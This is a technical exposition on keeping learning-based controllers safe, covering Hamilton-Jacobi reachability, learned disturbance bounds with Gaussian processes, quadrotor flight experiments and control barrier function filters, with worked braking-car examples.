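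A simpler problem shows why. Suppose a current can push a boat at 1 m/s towards either bank of a canal 20 m wide. A boat |y| metres from the middle takes at least 10 − |y| seconds to reach a bank. This function is zero at both banks, and its slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at the peak in the middle. But another function is also zero at both banks and has a slope of 1 or −1 at all but three points. It rises from 0 at each bank to 5 halfway to the middle, then falls back to 0 in the middle. It therefore gives a time of 0 seconds for a boat in the middle, when the correct time is 10 seconds.

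A viscosity solution must also pass a test at the kinks. In the canal problem, any smooth curve that touches the graph from above must have a slope of size at most 1 at that point, and one that touches it from below must have a slope of size at least 1. The true solution passes because curves touching its peak from above have slopes between −1 and 1, and no smooth curve can touch the peak from below. The false solution fails because a horizontal line, with slope 0, touches its dip from below. The Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation has a test of the same form, and the value function of the game is the only solution that passes it. The name "viscosity solution" comes from an older method of finding such solutions, which adds a small smoothing term, like the viscosity of a fluid, and lets it shrink to zero.

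### When to override the learner

Once V is known, the learner may take any action while V(s) > 0. Otherwise, a controller imposes the optimal safe action, the u that maximizes the worst-case rate of change of V, ∇V · f(s, u, d). Engineers call this a least-restrictive control law because it does not restrict the learner's actions anywhere in the interior of the safe set.

At the edge, any action that keeps V from falling would be enough. Fisac and colleagues prefer the optimal action because it raises V the most, which helps if the model is slightly wrong. The optimal action is usually extreme. For example, a vehicle that steers by its turn rate would turn fully left or fully right, depending on the sign of one slope of V. Similarly, a learner that keeps accelerating towards a wall would make the car switch abruptly between accelerating and full braking. Engineers can soften this switching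 by using V as a control barrier function, which tightens the limit on the action gradually.

A controller that acts only every tenth of a second must also take over early. At 20 m/s, with braking uncertain by up to 1 m/s², a tenth of a second of full acceleration can lower V by 5.1 m, because the car moves closer to the wall and gains speed, so it needs more room to stop. The controller should therefore take over at V = 5.1 m. This is safe because, as Fisac and colleagues prove, the states with V ≥ α form a robustly controlled invariant set for every α ≥ 0. All this depends on the disturbance bound, which they estimate from the system's own data.

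### Reaching a goal as well as staying safe

The same equation can handle tasks with a goal. *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues, 2026) starts from five standard tasks: being in a given set at a final time, reaching a target by that time, staying within constraints until then, and each of the first two combined with constraints. Earlier work had established the theory of these tasks separately, under different assumptions, and no single task included all the others.

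In the generalized reach-avoid task of Hirsch and colleagues, the system must obey its constraints until it either reaches a target or is in a given terminal set at the final time. The generalization keeps the same differential equation and only makes the condition at the final time more flexible. They prove that the value function is the equation's unique continuous viscosity solution, and their proof allows moving targets, moving obstacles and dynamics that change abruptly at known times.

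In practice, this lets engineers chain tasks exactly. Suppose a drone must land within a minute or, failing that, still be able to fly safely forever. The engineer first computes the safety value function, then uses it to define the terminal set for the landing task. Solving the two tasks separately and taking the better value would miss states from which the drone can guarantee that it will either land or stay safe, but can't guarantee either one in advance because the outcome depends on the wind. Chaining doesn't reduce the computation, since each task needs its own solution over the full state space.

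### Solving the equation on a grid

For most systems nobody has a formula for V, so a computer stores its values at grid points. *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) describes the standard procedure. The program sets V = l at every point and works backwards in small time steps. In each step it estimates the slopes of V from neighbouring points, finds the best action and the worst disturbance for those slopes, and computes a new value for V. It keeps the lower of the old and new values at each point, so that a dangerous moment still counts after the system has passed it. The program also adds a little artificial smoothing for stability and keeps the time step short enough that information travels less than one grid cell per step.

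The result approaches the true V as the grid becomes finer, but on any given grid the edge of the set is uncertain. Weekly and Bayen compared their program with an established one on a pursuit problem with four state variables, and their unsafe set was 7.1–7.5% smaller. Most of the gap came from how the two programs extrapolate values beyond the grid, and most of the rest came from the amount of smoothing. When both settings matched, the sets agreed to within 0.6%. A 7% difference between two reasonable settings is a good reason to leave a margin by switching to the safe action before V reaches zero.

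The larger problem is the number of points. With 100 points per state variable and four bytes for each stored value, the grid needs:

| State variables | Grid points | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁴ | 40 kilobytes |
| 4 | 10⁸ | 400 megabytes |
| 6 | 10¹² | 4 terabytes |
| 12 | 10²⁴ | 4 trillion terabytes |

The mathematician Richard Bellman named this growth the curse of dimensionality in 1957. Even a drone has twelve variables if the model includes its position, velocity, orientation and rate of rotation, with three numbers for each.

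Estimates of the practical limit vary little. In *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Decoupled Systems*, Chen and Tomlin (2015) wrote that problems become intractable at about five dimensions. In *Algorithms for Overcoming the Curse of Dimensionality for Certain Hamilton-Jacobi Equations*, Darbon and Osher (2016) considered grid methods essentially impossible in four or more dimensions. The 2024 survey by Ganai and colleagues found that engineers had used the method on systems with at most six dimensions. Better computers cannot raise this limit much when each extra variable multiplies the number of grid points by 100.

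Ganai and colleagues are also sceptical about methods for getting around the limit. Many of these methods assume a special property, such as convexity, or exploit special structure in the dynamics. They also need a model of the system, and they may not scale to the systems that learned policies control, which often have more than 20 state variables.

### Splitting the system into parts

Chen and Tomlin showed that if a system's parts do not influence each other, an engineer can solve each part separately and combine the results exactly. *Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear Systems* (Chen, Herbert and colleagues, 2016) extended this to parts that share some state variables and controls. Each part must be self-contained, meaning that how it changes depends only on its own variables and the controls.

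The main example is a car that drives at constant speed and steers by its turn rate. Its state consists of two position variables, p and q, and a heading. The changes in p and q each depend only on the heading, so the pairs (p, heading) and (q, heading) are both self-contained. Suppose the car must not be in a square obstacle at a given moment. It avoids the square if either p or q is outside the square's range then, so the car is in danger only if it can avoid neither the range of p nor the range of q. The unsafe set in three dimensions is therefore the overlap of two sets that the computer can find in two dimensions.

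With 251 points per dimension, the direct calculation used about 16 million grid points and took about 80 minutes. The split calculation used about 126,000 points and took about 30 seconds, and the resulting sets were indistinguishable.

Whether the method works, though, depends on the shape of the constraint. If the car has to stay inside a square courtyard, it fails as soon as either coordinate leaves its range. It therefore needs a single steering action that is safe for both, but one part may require a left turn while the other requires a right turn. For this kind of constraint, the method works only if the parts share no controls.

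A disturbance that affects both parts makes the result conservative. The computation for each part assumes the worst wind for that part, but the same wind may not be worst for both. The combined unsafe set is then too large, so the system remains safe but is restricted more than necessary.

Safety is harder to compute over a whole period than at one moment, because the car may be forced into the range of p at one time and the range of q at another without ever entering the square. Chen and colleagues therefore combine the parts for each moment separately, then take the union over all moments. By their theorem, this gives the complete tube if the unsafe set for every moment contains at least one state.

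That condition is not sufficient. Suppose a boat is drifting downstream and its pilot can only choose a speed from 1 to 2 m/s. A barrier 10 cm thick spans the river, and all the water more than 100 m beyond it is also forbidden. A boat 1 m from the barrier's far side will hit the barrier within a second whatever the pilot does. At 1 m/s it would be inside the barrier between 0.9 and 1 seconds from now, and at 2 m/s between 0.45 and 0.5 seconds. There is no single moment at which every choice of speed puts the boat in the barrier, so the union leaves this state out. The theorem's condition still holds, because the forbidden water downstream provides an unsafe state for every moment. This error makes an unsafe state look safe, so an engineer should check a tube built this way before relying on it.

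When a system can be split into parts, the computation needs far fewer grid points. Chen and colleagues split a drone model with six state variables into two parts with four each, which at 100 points per variable reduces the grid from 10¹² points to 2 × 10⁸. They also split a ten-variable drone model into parts with four, four and two variables. For this larger model, they computed the states from which the drone could reach a target within one second despite wind, rather than a safe set.

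If the parts are not self-contained, the engineer can drop a state variable from a part and treat it as a disturbance. The result is conservative, but it can be useless if the variable is important. If the braking car's model kept only the distance and treated the speed as a disturbance between 0 and 20 m/s, no distance would be safe, because in the worst case the car never slows down.

Problems with several vehicles can be split in another way. Bansal and colleagues describe a scheme that ranks the vehicles, so that each one treats those ranked above it as moving obstacles. Another scheme solves the game for each pair of vehicles and adds a program that assigns which vehicle should avoid which. The second scheme produced a safety proof for three vehicles, which had been infeasible with a joint calculation.

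### Solving for one state at a time

A controller needs V and its slopes only at the current state, so computing the whole grid is wasteful. Darbon and Osher avoid the grid with a formula that the mathematician Eberhard Hopf published in 1965. It applies to the equation ∂φ/∂t + H(∇φ) = 0, where φ(s, t) is the margin after t seconds and φ(s, 0) = J(s). The formula is

φ(s, t) = max over p of { p · s − J*(p) − tH(p) }, where J*(p) = max over s of { p · s − J(s) }.

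A convex function J is the upper envelope of its tangent planes, and the tangent plane with slope p is p · s − J*(p). Because H depends only on the slope, each plane moves down at the constant rate H(p) without tilting. The solution at time t is the upper envelope of the moved planes. With 12 state variables, the computer has to find the 12 numbers in the best p instead of filling a grid with 10²⁴ points. That p is also the gradient that determines the optimal action.

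Suppose that failure means entering a ball of radius 1 and that a disturbance can push the state in any direction at speed 1. Let J(s) = (‖s‖² − 1)/2, which is negative inside the ball. The formula gives φ = ((‖s‖ − t)² − 1)/2 for states farther than t from the centre. This is negative when ‖s‖ is less than 1 + t, so the danger zone is a ball whose radius grows by 1 each second. The answer is the same in 2 dimensions or 200. In tests on a laptop, Darbon and Osher evaluated high-dimensional solutions in 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴ seconds each.

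The formula requires J to be convex, which makes the failure region convex too, and H to be independent of the state. Linear systems meet the second condition after a change of coordinates, although H then varies with time and the formula contains an integral. When an agent and a disturbance compete, H may not be convex, and an optimizer can get stuck before it finds the best p. Since φ is a maximum, any trial p gives a lower bound on the margin, so a poor search only makes the agent too cautious. A more serious limitation is that the basic formula measures the margin only at the final moment. Evaluating it at many moments leaves the same gap as in the boat and barrier example.

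For nonlinear systems, *Conservative Linear Envelopes for Nonlinear, High-Dimensional, Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* and the related *State-Augmented Linear Games with Antagonistic Error for High-Dimensional, Nonlinear Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (both Sharpless, Chow and Herbert, 2024) replace the dynamics with a linear model and treat the model's error as an additional adversary. If the bound on that error is correct, the result is conservative.

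This adds more caution when the state can vary over a wider range. If a model replaces sin θ with θ, for example, the error is at most about 0.02 for angles up to 0.5 radians but reaches 0.16 at 1 radian. Here, doubling the range makes the artificial disturbance almost eight times as large. The bound also holds only within the chosen range, so the engineer has to ensure that the state stays there.

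Another approach looks for coordinates in which the nonlinear system becomes linear. If x changes at the rate −x and y at the rate −y + x², the second equation is nonlinear. Adding z = x² as a third variable, which changes at the rate −2z, makes all three equations linear. Koopman theory generalizes this method, but many systems need infinitely many extra variables, so engineers have to keep only some of them. *Spectral Koopman-Hopf Formula for Reachability with Adversary* (2026) combines Koopman theory with Hopf's formula to analyze nonlinear systems that face an adversary.

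### Recomputing the set while the robot moves

Engineers have usually computed V in advance, which takes minutes to hours, and stored it for the robot to look up. If the wind strengthens or an obstacle moves, the stored set is out of date. In 2026 Weekly and Bayen presented a grid solver fast enough to recompute V inside a robot's control loop. It handles two to four state variables.

On an NVIDIA RTX 4000 Ada, a workstation graphics processor, the solver solved a two-aircraft pursuit problem with three state variables 112 times per second, using 51 points per variable. It solved a four-variable pursuit problem 61 times per second, using 31 points per variable. In single precision, it was 5.9 to 17.5 times as fast as the established program on the same hardware. On an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Thor, a computer small enough to build into a robot, it solved the two problems 35 and 19 times per second.

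These speeds require coarse grids and short horizons. Over a range of 100 m, 31 points are more than 3 m apart, and the three-variable problem covers only two seconds, so a positive value does not guarantee safety beyond that. With 51 points per variable, the four-variable problem takes 0.22 seconds, 13.5 times as long as with 31. Weekly and Bayen leave the most relevant test to future work. It would compare robots that recompute the set with robots that use a stored one, under changing conditions. Their closed-loop demonstration was a simulation that assigned drones to wildfires.

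They say that the exponential growth remains and that their solver only reduces the constant factors. At the speed of their four-variable solution, and with the same 31 points per variable, a problem with six variables would take about 16 seconds and one with 12 would take more than 400 years. For problems with more than four variables, they recommend decomposition or learned approximations such as DeepReach, which trains a neural network to represent V.

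## Keeping a learner safe when the model is uncertain

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability guarantees safety only if the real disturbance stays within the assumed bound. The braking car hit the wall because its brakes lost 2 m/s² of deceleration and the engineer had allowed for a loss of only 1 m/s². But a very wide bound can leave the learner almost no room to explore. If the engineer allows for a loss of 4 m/s², the car needs 200 m to stop from 20 m/s. With an allowance of 5 m/s², a car moving towards the wall is not safe at any distance.

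Running a machine safely requires a bound on the model's error, but nobody knows the right bound before the machine has run. Jeremy Gillula, Claire Tomlin and their colleagues began publishing methods for this problem in 2012 and tested them mainly on quadrotors, small helicopters with four rotors.

### Learning the disturbance in flight

The first method, Guaranteed Safe Online Learning via Reachability, uses a wide, fixed bound on the disturbances the system might meet. The engineer computes V for the worst disturbance within that bound, and a controller overrides the learner only at the edge of the safe set. If the bound is correct, the learner's mistakes cannot cause a failure. *Guaranteeing safe online machine learning via reachability analysis* (Gillula, 2013) describes a test in which a quadrotor had to keep a ground vehicle in view while building a model of how the vehicle moved.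 The vehicle's dynamics were unknown but had known bounds.

A fixed bound on the disturbance does not tighten as the system gathers data. If the engineer allows for a brake loss of 4 m/s² and the loss measured over a hundred stops is about 1 m/s², the car must still brake 200 m from the wall. *Reducing Conservativeness in Safety Guarantees by Learning Disturbances Online* (Gillula and Tomlin, 2012) presents an iterated version that learns the disturbance from data and periodically recomputes the safe set while the learner keeps running. The bound can also vary with the state, which is useful for a quadrotor because the air from its rotors behaves differently near the floor, and a bound wide enough for the floor may be too wide for the rest of the room. In Gillula and Tomlin's test, a quadrotor learned an altitude controller that outperformed their hand-tuned one.

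Narrowing a bound is riskier than keeping it wide. Akametalu, Kaynama and colleagues objected in *Reachability-Based Safe Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2014) that the iterated method had no principled way to handle measurement noise, outliers or states that the system had not visited. For example, a quadrotor that has flown only at 1.5 m has no measurements from 0.1 m, yet the safe set depends on the disturbance there.

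### A bound from a Gaussian process

Akametalu and colleagues first measure the disturbance from flight data by subtracting the acceleration the model predicts from the acceleration they observe. If the model predicts that the car will slow at 5 m/s² but the car slows at 4 m/s², the disturbance in that state is a 1 m/s² loss of braking.

They then estimate the disturbance in all other states with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Its kernel determines how strongly the disturbances in two states are correlated. With one state variable, the kernel they use gives the correlation

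ρ = exp(−r²/(2ℓ²)),

where r is the distance between the states and ℓ is a length that sets how quickly the disturbance is likely to vary. Suppose that, before any measurements, the disturbance in every state has mean zero and standard deviation σ. After one exact measurement d₁, the disturbance at distance r has a normal distribution with mean ρd₁ and standard deviation σ√(1 − ρ²).

For example, suppose the brake loss depends on speed, with σ = 1 m/s² and ℓ = 5 m/s, and the car measures a loss of 1 m/s² at 10 m/s. At 12 m/s, ρ is 0.92, and the loss lies between 0.2 and 1.7 m/s² with 95% probability. At 20 m/s, ρ is only 0.14, and the interval is −1.8 to 2.1 m/s², almost as wide as it was before the measurement. The interval therefore widens as the car's speed gets further from the speeds where it has data.

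With many noisy measurements, matrices replace the single numbers in these formulas. Akametalu and colleagues bound the disturbance at every grid point by the mean plus or minus two standard deviations, then solve the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation with these bounds. They update the bounds in batches because the Gaussian process's computing time grows with the cube of the number of measurements, and V is also slow to compute.

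### Why one valid level is enough

A bound that holds with 95% probability in each state will probably be wrong in some states, but the system can still be safe. Akametalu and colleagues proved that the bound only has to be correct on a single level set of V, the states where V equals some nonnegative number α.

If the bound is correct everywhere on the surface V = α and the controller applies the optimal safe action there, that action stops V from falling, so the state cannot leave the region where V ≥ α. This holds even if the bound is wrong elsewhere.

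Suppose the engineer allows for a brake loss of up to 1 m/s², which gives V = x − v²/8. The true loss is 2 m/s² on a slippery stretch covering the last 10 m before the wall, and 1 m/s² elsewhere. A car that brakes along the edge of the computed safe set, V = 0, reaches the slippery stretch at 8.9 m/s and hits the wall at 4.5 m/s. If it brakes along V = 10, it stops 10 m from the wall, just before the slippery stretch. Braking along V = 10 is safe despite the wrong bound because every state with V = 10 is at least 10 m from the wall, where the bound is correct.

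### Retreating to a higher level

Because the engineer does not know in advance which levels are valid, Akametalu and colleagues compare each new measurement with the bound during the flight. Their reliability margin is 1 when the measured disturbance is in the middle of the predicted interval, 0 at either end and negative outside. For example, if the predicted loss is between 0 and 2 m/s², a measured loss of 1.9 m/s² gives a margin of 0.1.

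When the margin falls to a chosen threshold, the controller raises its takeover level from 0 to the current value of V. If this happens at V = 6, the learner may act only where V is greater than 6. Further bad measurements can raise the level again, and it returns to 0 only after the system computes a new bound. The system stays safe if at least one level is valid between 0 and the value of V when the margin reached the threshold.

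The warning has to come while the car can still avoid the wall. If the car reaches the slippery stretch at V = 0, it is already braking fully when it first measures the larger loss, so it cannot stop in time. The theory therefore assumes that the disturbance changes gradually from state to state, and Fisac and colleagues calculate how much warning this gives. Suppose the measured disturbance is 0.5 m/s² inside the bound. If the disturbance and the bound can each change by at most 0.1 m/s² per unit of distance between states, and the state moves at most 5 units per second, the bound will hold for at least another 0.5/((0.1 + 0.1) × 5) = 0.5 seconds.

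Akametalu and colleagues tested this method on a quadrotor's vertical flight, using a model with three state variables: altitude, vertical speed and rotor speed. The 60-second reference path deliberately led the quadrotor too close to the floor and the ceiling. The first flight used a wide bound, which was consistent with the measurements. The Gaussian process then produced a narrower bound and a larger safe set, which turned out to be too large. Five seconds into the second flight, the margin fell below the threshold of 0.1, and the controller raised its level. It did so several times and kept the quadrotor safe. The system then used data from this flight to compute a third safe set, between the first two in size.

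They then gave the quadrotor an initial disturbance bound ten times smaller than in the earlier test, which was too small for the real disturbance. Without online validation, the quadrotor left its computed safe set several times and hit the ground twice. With validation, it immediately measured disturbances outside the bound and kept retreating until it reached the state with the highest V on its grid. It stayed there until it had computed a better model, and it did not hit the ground.

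The theorem does not cover this success, because the measurements were outside the bound from the start. The published comparison shows only one flight with each controller. Still, the comparison illustrates that when the model is wrong everywhere, the method gives up the task for a while instead of continuing to rely on V.

### Two tests of confidence

The reliability margin applies to each measurement separately. In 2017 Fisac and colleagues replaced it with probabilities based on all the measurements so far. They proposed two tests, one for the current state and one for a whole level of V.

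The local test calculates the probability that the bound is correct in the current state. Just after the system computes a bound, this probability equals the value p that the engineer chose, such as 95%. Suppose the expected brake loss is 1 m/s² with a standard deviation of 0.5, so the 95% bound runs from 0.02 to 1.98 m/s². If new measurements raise the expected loss to 1.7 m/s² and the standard deviation stays the same, the probability falls to 71%. With a threshold of 80%, the safe controller would take over.

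A local confidence of 80% means that the safe action has at least an 80% probability of keeping V from falling at that moment. This confidence level guarantees nothing about the states the system will reach later.

The global test calculates the probability that the bound is correct everywhere on at least one level set of V between 0 and its current value. If the controller takes over when this probability falls to 90%, the system has at least a 90% chance of staying safe forever, assuming the Gaussian process describes the disturbance correctly.

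Even if the bound is likely to hold in each state of a level, it may be unlikely to hold in all of them at once. If the disturbances in 25 states were independent and the bound held in each with 95% probability, the probability of it holding in all 25 would be only 28%. Correlations between nearby states make the real figure higher, but a level usually contains infinitely many states. Fisac and colleagues approximate the probability from a sample of states, and the numerical methods they used could handle only about 25 at once. They suggest testing each level separately and using the best result, which gives a lower bound on the global confidence. Even this may be too slow for a robot's onboard computer, so their flights used only the local test.

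The engineer must choose both p and the confidence threshold. A value of p close to 1 widens the disturbance bound and can leave no safe set, while a lower p gives the learner more room but makes later measurements more likely to contradict the bound. The confidence threshold determines how soon the controller reacts. Small deviations trigger an override if the threshold is close to p, but a much lower threshold makes the disturbance more likely to leave the bound before the controller intervenes.

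### Learning to fly without crashing

Fisac and colleagues tested their framework in three flight experiments, in which a quadrotor learned to control its altitude. The constraint set covered altitudes from 0 m (the floor of the room) to 2.8 m (the ceiling). The model had two state variables, altitude and vertical speed.

In the first experiment, the quadrotor started in mid-air with all the weights in the learner's policy set to zero. The experiment assumed a disturbance of up to ±1.5 m/s² everywhere, with both the learning of new bounds and the validation switched off. The policy first let the quadrotor fall. At the edge of the safe set, the safety controller applied full thrust, and the quadrotor stopped a short distance above the floor. Control then switched back and forth between the learner and the safety controller for a while. After about 40 seconds the learner got the quadrotor to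 climb, and after about 60 seconds it was roughly following the target path, which alternated between 1.5 m and 0.1 m. By then the safety controller was intervening only during steep descents. The quadrotor never crashed, although the initial policy would have crashed it at once without the safety controller.

The second experiment started with the same ±1.5 m/s² bound and a hand-tuned policy, but the system could learn new bounds. After 10 seconds of flight, it fitted a Gaussian process to the data and recomputed V, which took about 2 seconds. The new bound was too narrow because it relied on only a few data points. The quadrotor soon measured disturbances close to the edge of the bound, and the local test repeatedly stopped it from approaching the floor. After 20 seconds of data, the system computed another safe set, smaller than the second but larger than the first, and loss of confidence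 triggered no further overrides.

Here the second estimate of the safe set was too large, and the validation prevented an accident until the system corrected it. Even when the first estimate is cautious, later ones may not grow steadily or stay inside the true safe set.

In the third experiment, Fisac and colleagues switched on a fan after about 45 seconds. The fan stood on the floor and pointed slightly upwards, so its effect grew as the quadrotor descended. The quadrotor used some of its power to resist the sideways push, which disturbed its vertical motion. They had assumed a disturbance bound of ±2 m/s², which was ample without the fan. The quadrotor hit the ground repeatedly when it flew without validation. With validation, it detected the change near the floor and avoided that region for the rest of the flight.

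The fan was a favourable test in one respect, because a disturbance that grows gradually gives the controller time to react. Like the slippery stretch in front of the wall, an abrupt change close to the floor would give the controller less warning.

### What the guarantees depend on

The flights used models with only two or three state variables. *A Learning-Based Approach to Safety for Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Akametalu, 2018) restricts its examples to systems with two to four. In the 2017 flights, a separate controller kept the quadrotor level, so the safety analysis could ignore its sideways motion.

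A motion capture system also measured the full state. A robot that has to estimate its own position and speed would add its estimation errors to the measured disturbance, and the methods do not account for this.

Another restriction is that the disturbance in these experiments depends on the state but not on the action. Suppose a weak battery reduces a quadrotor's thrust by 10%. At hover, thrust must provide 9.8 m/s² to balance gravity, so the loss is about 1 m/s². If full thrust is twice as strong, the loss at full thrust is about 2 m/s². A bound learned while hovering would therefore be too narrow for an emergency climb. Fisac and colleagues say their theory can be adapted to disturbances that depend on the action, but the Gaussian process would then need data for different actions as well as states.

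The disturbance may also change over time, as it did when the fan started. Fisac and colleagues suggest adding time as another input to the Gaussian process, so that older measurements count for less. This would help with slow changes.

Finally, the probabilities are correct only if the kernel describes the real disturbance. Suppose a car's brakes lose 1 m/s² of deceleration at speeds up to 18 m/s, but overheat and lose 3 m/s² at higher speeds. If all the measurements come from below 18 m/s and ℓ is large, the Gaussian process will predict a loss of about 1 m/s² at 20 m/s, with a narrow bound. Fisac and colleagues fit ℓ and the other kernel parameters to the flight data, but fitting cannot account for a change that is not in the data. Their approach replaces an assumed bound with an assumption about how the disturbance varies. This assumption is usually weaker, and measurements can reveal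 some of its errors, but the guarantee still depends on it.

### Faster updates and larger systems

Several later methods make it practical to update the safe set for systems with more state variables. In *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, Herbert, Choi and colleagues (2021) split the system into parts, start from the previous V instead of the margin function l, and refine a coarse grid over time. They tested this combination on a quadrotor model with ten state variables in unknown wind, split into one part with two variables and two with four.

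Starting the iteration from an old V is safe. If the old V is too high, each update lowers it towards the correct value. If it is too low, the updates cannot raise it above the correct value, so any remaining error makes the robot too cautious.

Shih, Meier and Rai, in *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics* (2020), avoid recomputing V on a grid. They argue that grid methods do not scale, and that robot arms easily violate the assumption that the disturbance is independent of the action. They assume instead that the equations of motion are known but some physical parameters, such as a link's mass or centre of mass, are not. They use reinforcement learning in simulation to train a safety policy that takes these parameters as input. During operation, the robot simulates this policy from its current state for a range of plausible parameters. If the smallest margin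 to failure in these simulations is large enough, the robot may take any action. Otherwise it follows the safety policy. After acting, it updates its estimate of the parameters from what happened.

With this approach, a simulated run that stays safe shows that failure can be avoided, even if the trained policy is not optimal. This result holds only for the tested parameters and the length of the simulation. Shih and colleagues applied the method in simulation to a quadrotor with eight state variables and an arm with six.

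Other methods keep the Gaussian process but replace the grid calculation. *Safe Learning of Quadrotor Dynamics Using Barrier Certificates* (2017) marks the safe region with a function that must satisfy an inequality in every state of the region. The algorithm checks the inequality at sample states, using fewer where the Gaussian process is more certain. Cao and Coogan calculate boxes that contain the states the system could reach. Their controller explores to collect measurements until it can reach its goal with high probability. While exploring, it always stays within reach of a small region known to be safe.

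### When conditions change from place to place

A controller can respond quickly to stronger wind if its learned value function takes the disturbance bound as an input, because it can enter the new bound instead of solving the equation again. *From Space to Time*, a 2025 paper on adapting such functions, points out that this approach assumes the same bound everywhere and at all times, so it fails if the disturbance varies from place to place.

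When the car is 50 m from the wall and moving at 20 m/s, V is 0 if the brake loss is at most 1 m/s², but about −17 m if the loss can reach 2 m/s². If the car enters a slippery stretch in this state, it can no longer guarantee to stop in time, even if it switches to the correct value function. The calculation therefore has to account for the slippery stretch before the car enters it. The 2025 method does this by treating a disturbance that varies over space as one that varies over time.

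Obstacles can change too. *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (Jang and Xiao, 2026) trains a single value function that takes the nearby obstacles as an input, so the robot can use it in a new scene after a few milliseconds of preparation. The method limits the margin function so that obstacles beyond a known distance cannot affect V, which allows training on small scenes and use in larger ones. An ordinary learned function could be too high for some rare arrangement of obstacles and wrongly mark a state as safe. To prevent this, the training searches for such errors and enlarges the safe set from a cautious estimate.

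### Safe sets directly from data

*Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Direct Construction of Safe Set from Trajectory Data* (2025) constructs a safe set without learning a model. The Hamiltonian is the term in the equation for the rate of change of V under the best action and the worst disturbance. The method calculates a lower bound on this term from recorded motion, using a known limit on how fast the dynamics can change from one state to another.

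Suppose a car braking fully at 20 m/s slows at 4 m/s², and its full-braking deceleration can change by at most 0.1 m/s² for each 1 m/s change in speed. At 15 m/s, its deceleration is then at least 3.5 m/s². Using such worst-case values everywhere gives an inner approximation of the safe set. The system can experiment inside this set and use the data to compute a larger one. Unlike a Gaussian process, the method does not need a probability distribution for the disturbance, but its guarantee fails if the assumed limit on the rate of change is too low.

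A high limit makes the method very cautious. If the deceleration could change by 0.5 m/s² for each metre per second of speed, the same measurement would guarantee only 1.5 m/s² at 15 m/s. *Data-Driven Hamiltonian Under Parametric Uncertainty* (November 2026) addresses this problem for systems whose unknown part is a weighted sum of known functions. If the brake loss has the form θ₁ + θ₂v, for example, two exact measurements at different speeds determine both parameters, and therefore the loss at every speed.

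The 2026 paper applies this idea to a lunar lander with six state variables and uses a neural network to solve for V. In random simulations, the computed safe set appeared to be a conservative approximation of the true one. The simulations support this but don't prove it, because the network adds its own approximation error.

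## Control barrier functions and filtering actions

Control barrier functions limit the learner's action gradually as the state approaches the edge of the safe set, which avoids the abrupt switching of a controller that takes over only at the edge. The limit is an inequality that a computer can check in the current state, without simulating the future. The engineer first has to supply a function h that describes a safe set, and finding h is the hard part.

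### The barrier condition

Most of the theory concerns control-affine systems, whose dynamics have the form

ṡ = f(s) + g(s)u.

Here f(s) is the rate at which the state changes when the action is zero, and g(s) gives the effect of each action. The set to be protected contains the states where h(s) ≥ 0. As the system moves, h changes at the rate L_f h + L_g h · u, where L_f h = ∇h · f(s) and L_g h = ∇h · g(s). The function h is a control barrier function if in every state some available action satisfies

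L_f h(s) + L_g h(s) · u ≥ −α(h(s)),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. A common choice is α(h) = γh, with a positive constant γ.

The condition lets h fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. With α(h) = γh, h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−γt), so h never reaches zero if it starts positive. At the edge of the set, where h = 0, h may not fall at all. In the 1940s Mitio Nagumo proved that, for a system without inputs, this edge condition is necessary and sufficient for the set to be invariant, provided that the gradient of h is not zero on the edge.

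Earlier barrier methods prohibited any decrease in h, even far from the edge of the safe set. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) argues that this is too restrictive. Under the older rule, a car 1,000 m from the wall at 20 m/s would have to brake fully at once, because any weaker braking reduces its margin. Changing the lower bound on h's rate of change from zero to −α(h) removes the problem.

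The new condition is also no stricter than necessary. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) state in *Control Barrier Functions* that if some controller keeps a closed and bounded set invariant, then h satisfies the condition on that set for some α, again provided the gradient is not zero at the edge. So if a filter is too cautious, the cause is the engineer's choice of h or α.

### Finding the nearest permitted action

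The filter replaces the learner's proposed action, u_L, with the closest action that satisfies the barrier condition. It solves

minimize ‖u − u_L‖² subject to L_f h(s) + L_g h(s) · u ≥ −α(h(s)),

along with any limits on u. This is a quadratic program, because the quantity to minimize is quadratic in u and the constraints are linear in u. The dynamics may be highly nonlinear in the state, but the state is known at the moment of decision, so L_f h, L_g h and α(h) are just numbers.

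Such programs are fast to solve because a solver can't get stuck in a local optimum and the unknowns are the actions, not the states. A drone with twelve state variables and four inputs gives a program with four unknowns. With a single barrier condition and no limits on u, the solution has a formula. If u_L satisfies the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, the filter moves u_L in the direction of L_g h until the condition holds with equality.

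For the car, let h = x − v²/(2a) with a = 5 m/s², and let α(h) = h. Then L_f h = −v and L_g h = −v/a, and the condition becomes

−v − (v/a)u ≥ −h, or braking of at least a(1 − h/v).

At 20 m/s this gives the following limits:

| Distance to the wall | h | Limit from the barrier filter | Limit from switching at the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 40 m | accelerate at up to 5 m/s² | none |
| 70 m | 30 m | accelerate at up to 2.5 m/s² | none |
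| 60 m | 20 m | do not accelerate | none |
| 50 m | 10 m | brake at 2.5 m/s² or more | none |
| 40 m | 0 m | brake at 5 m/s² | brake at 5 m/s² |

Suppose the learner always chooses to coast. If the car starts 60 m from the wall at 20 m/s, the filter makes it brake at 3 m/s² after one second, about 4 m/s² after two, and 4.7 m/s² at most. Near the wall, the car's speed in metres per second roughly equals its remaining distance in metres, so it keeps slowing down and never reaches the wall.

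To achieve this smoothness, the barrier filter restricts the car at distances where a switching controller would not yet intervene. The constant γ sets the tradeoff between smoothness and early intervention. With γ = 4 per second, the filter does not restrict a coasting car until it is 45 m from the wall, but the braking then builds up much faster. As γ grows, the filter's behavior approaches that of a switching controller.

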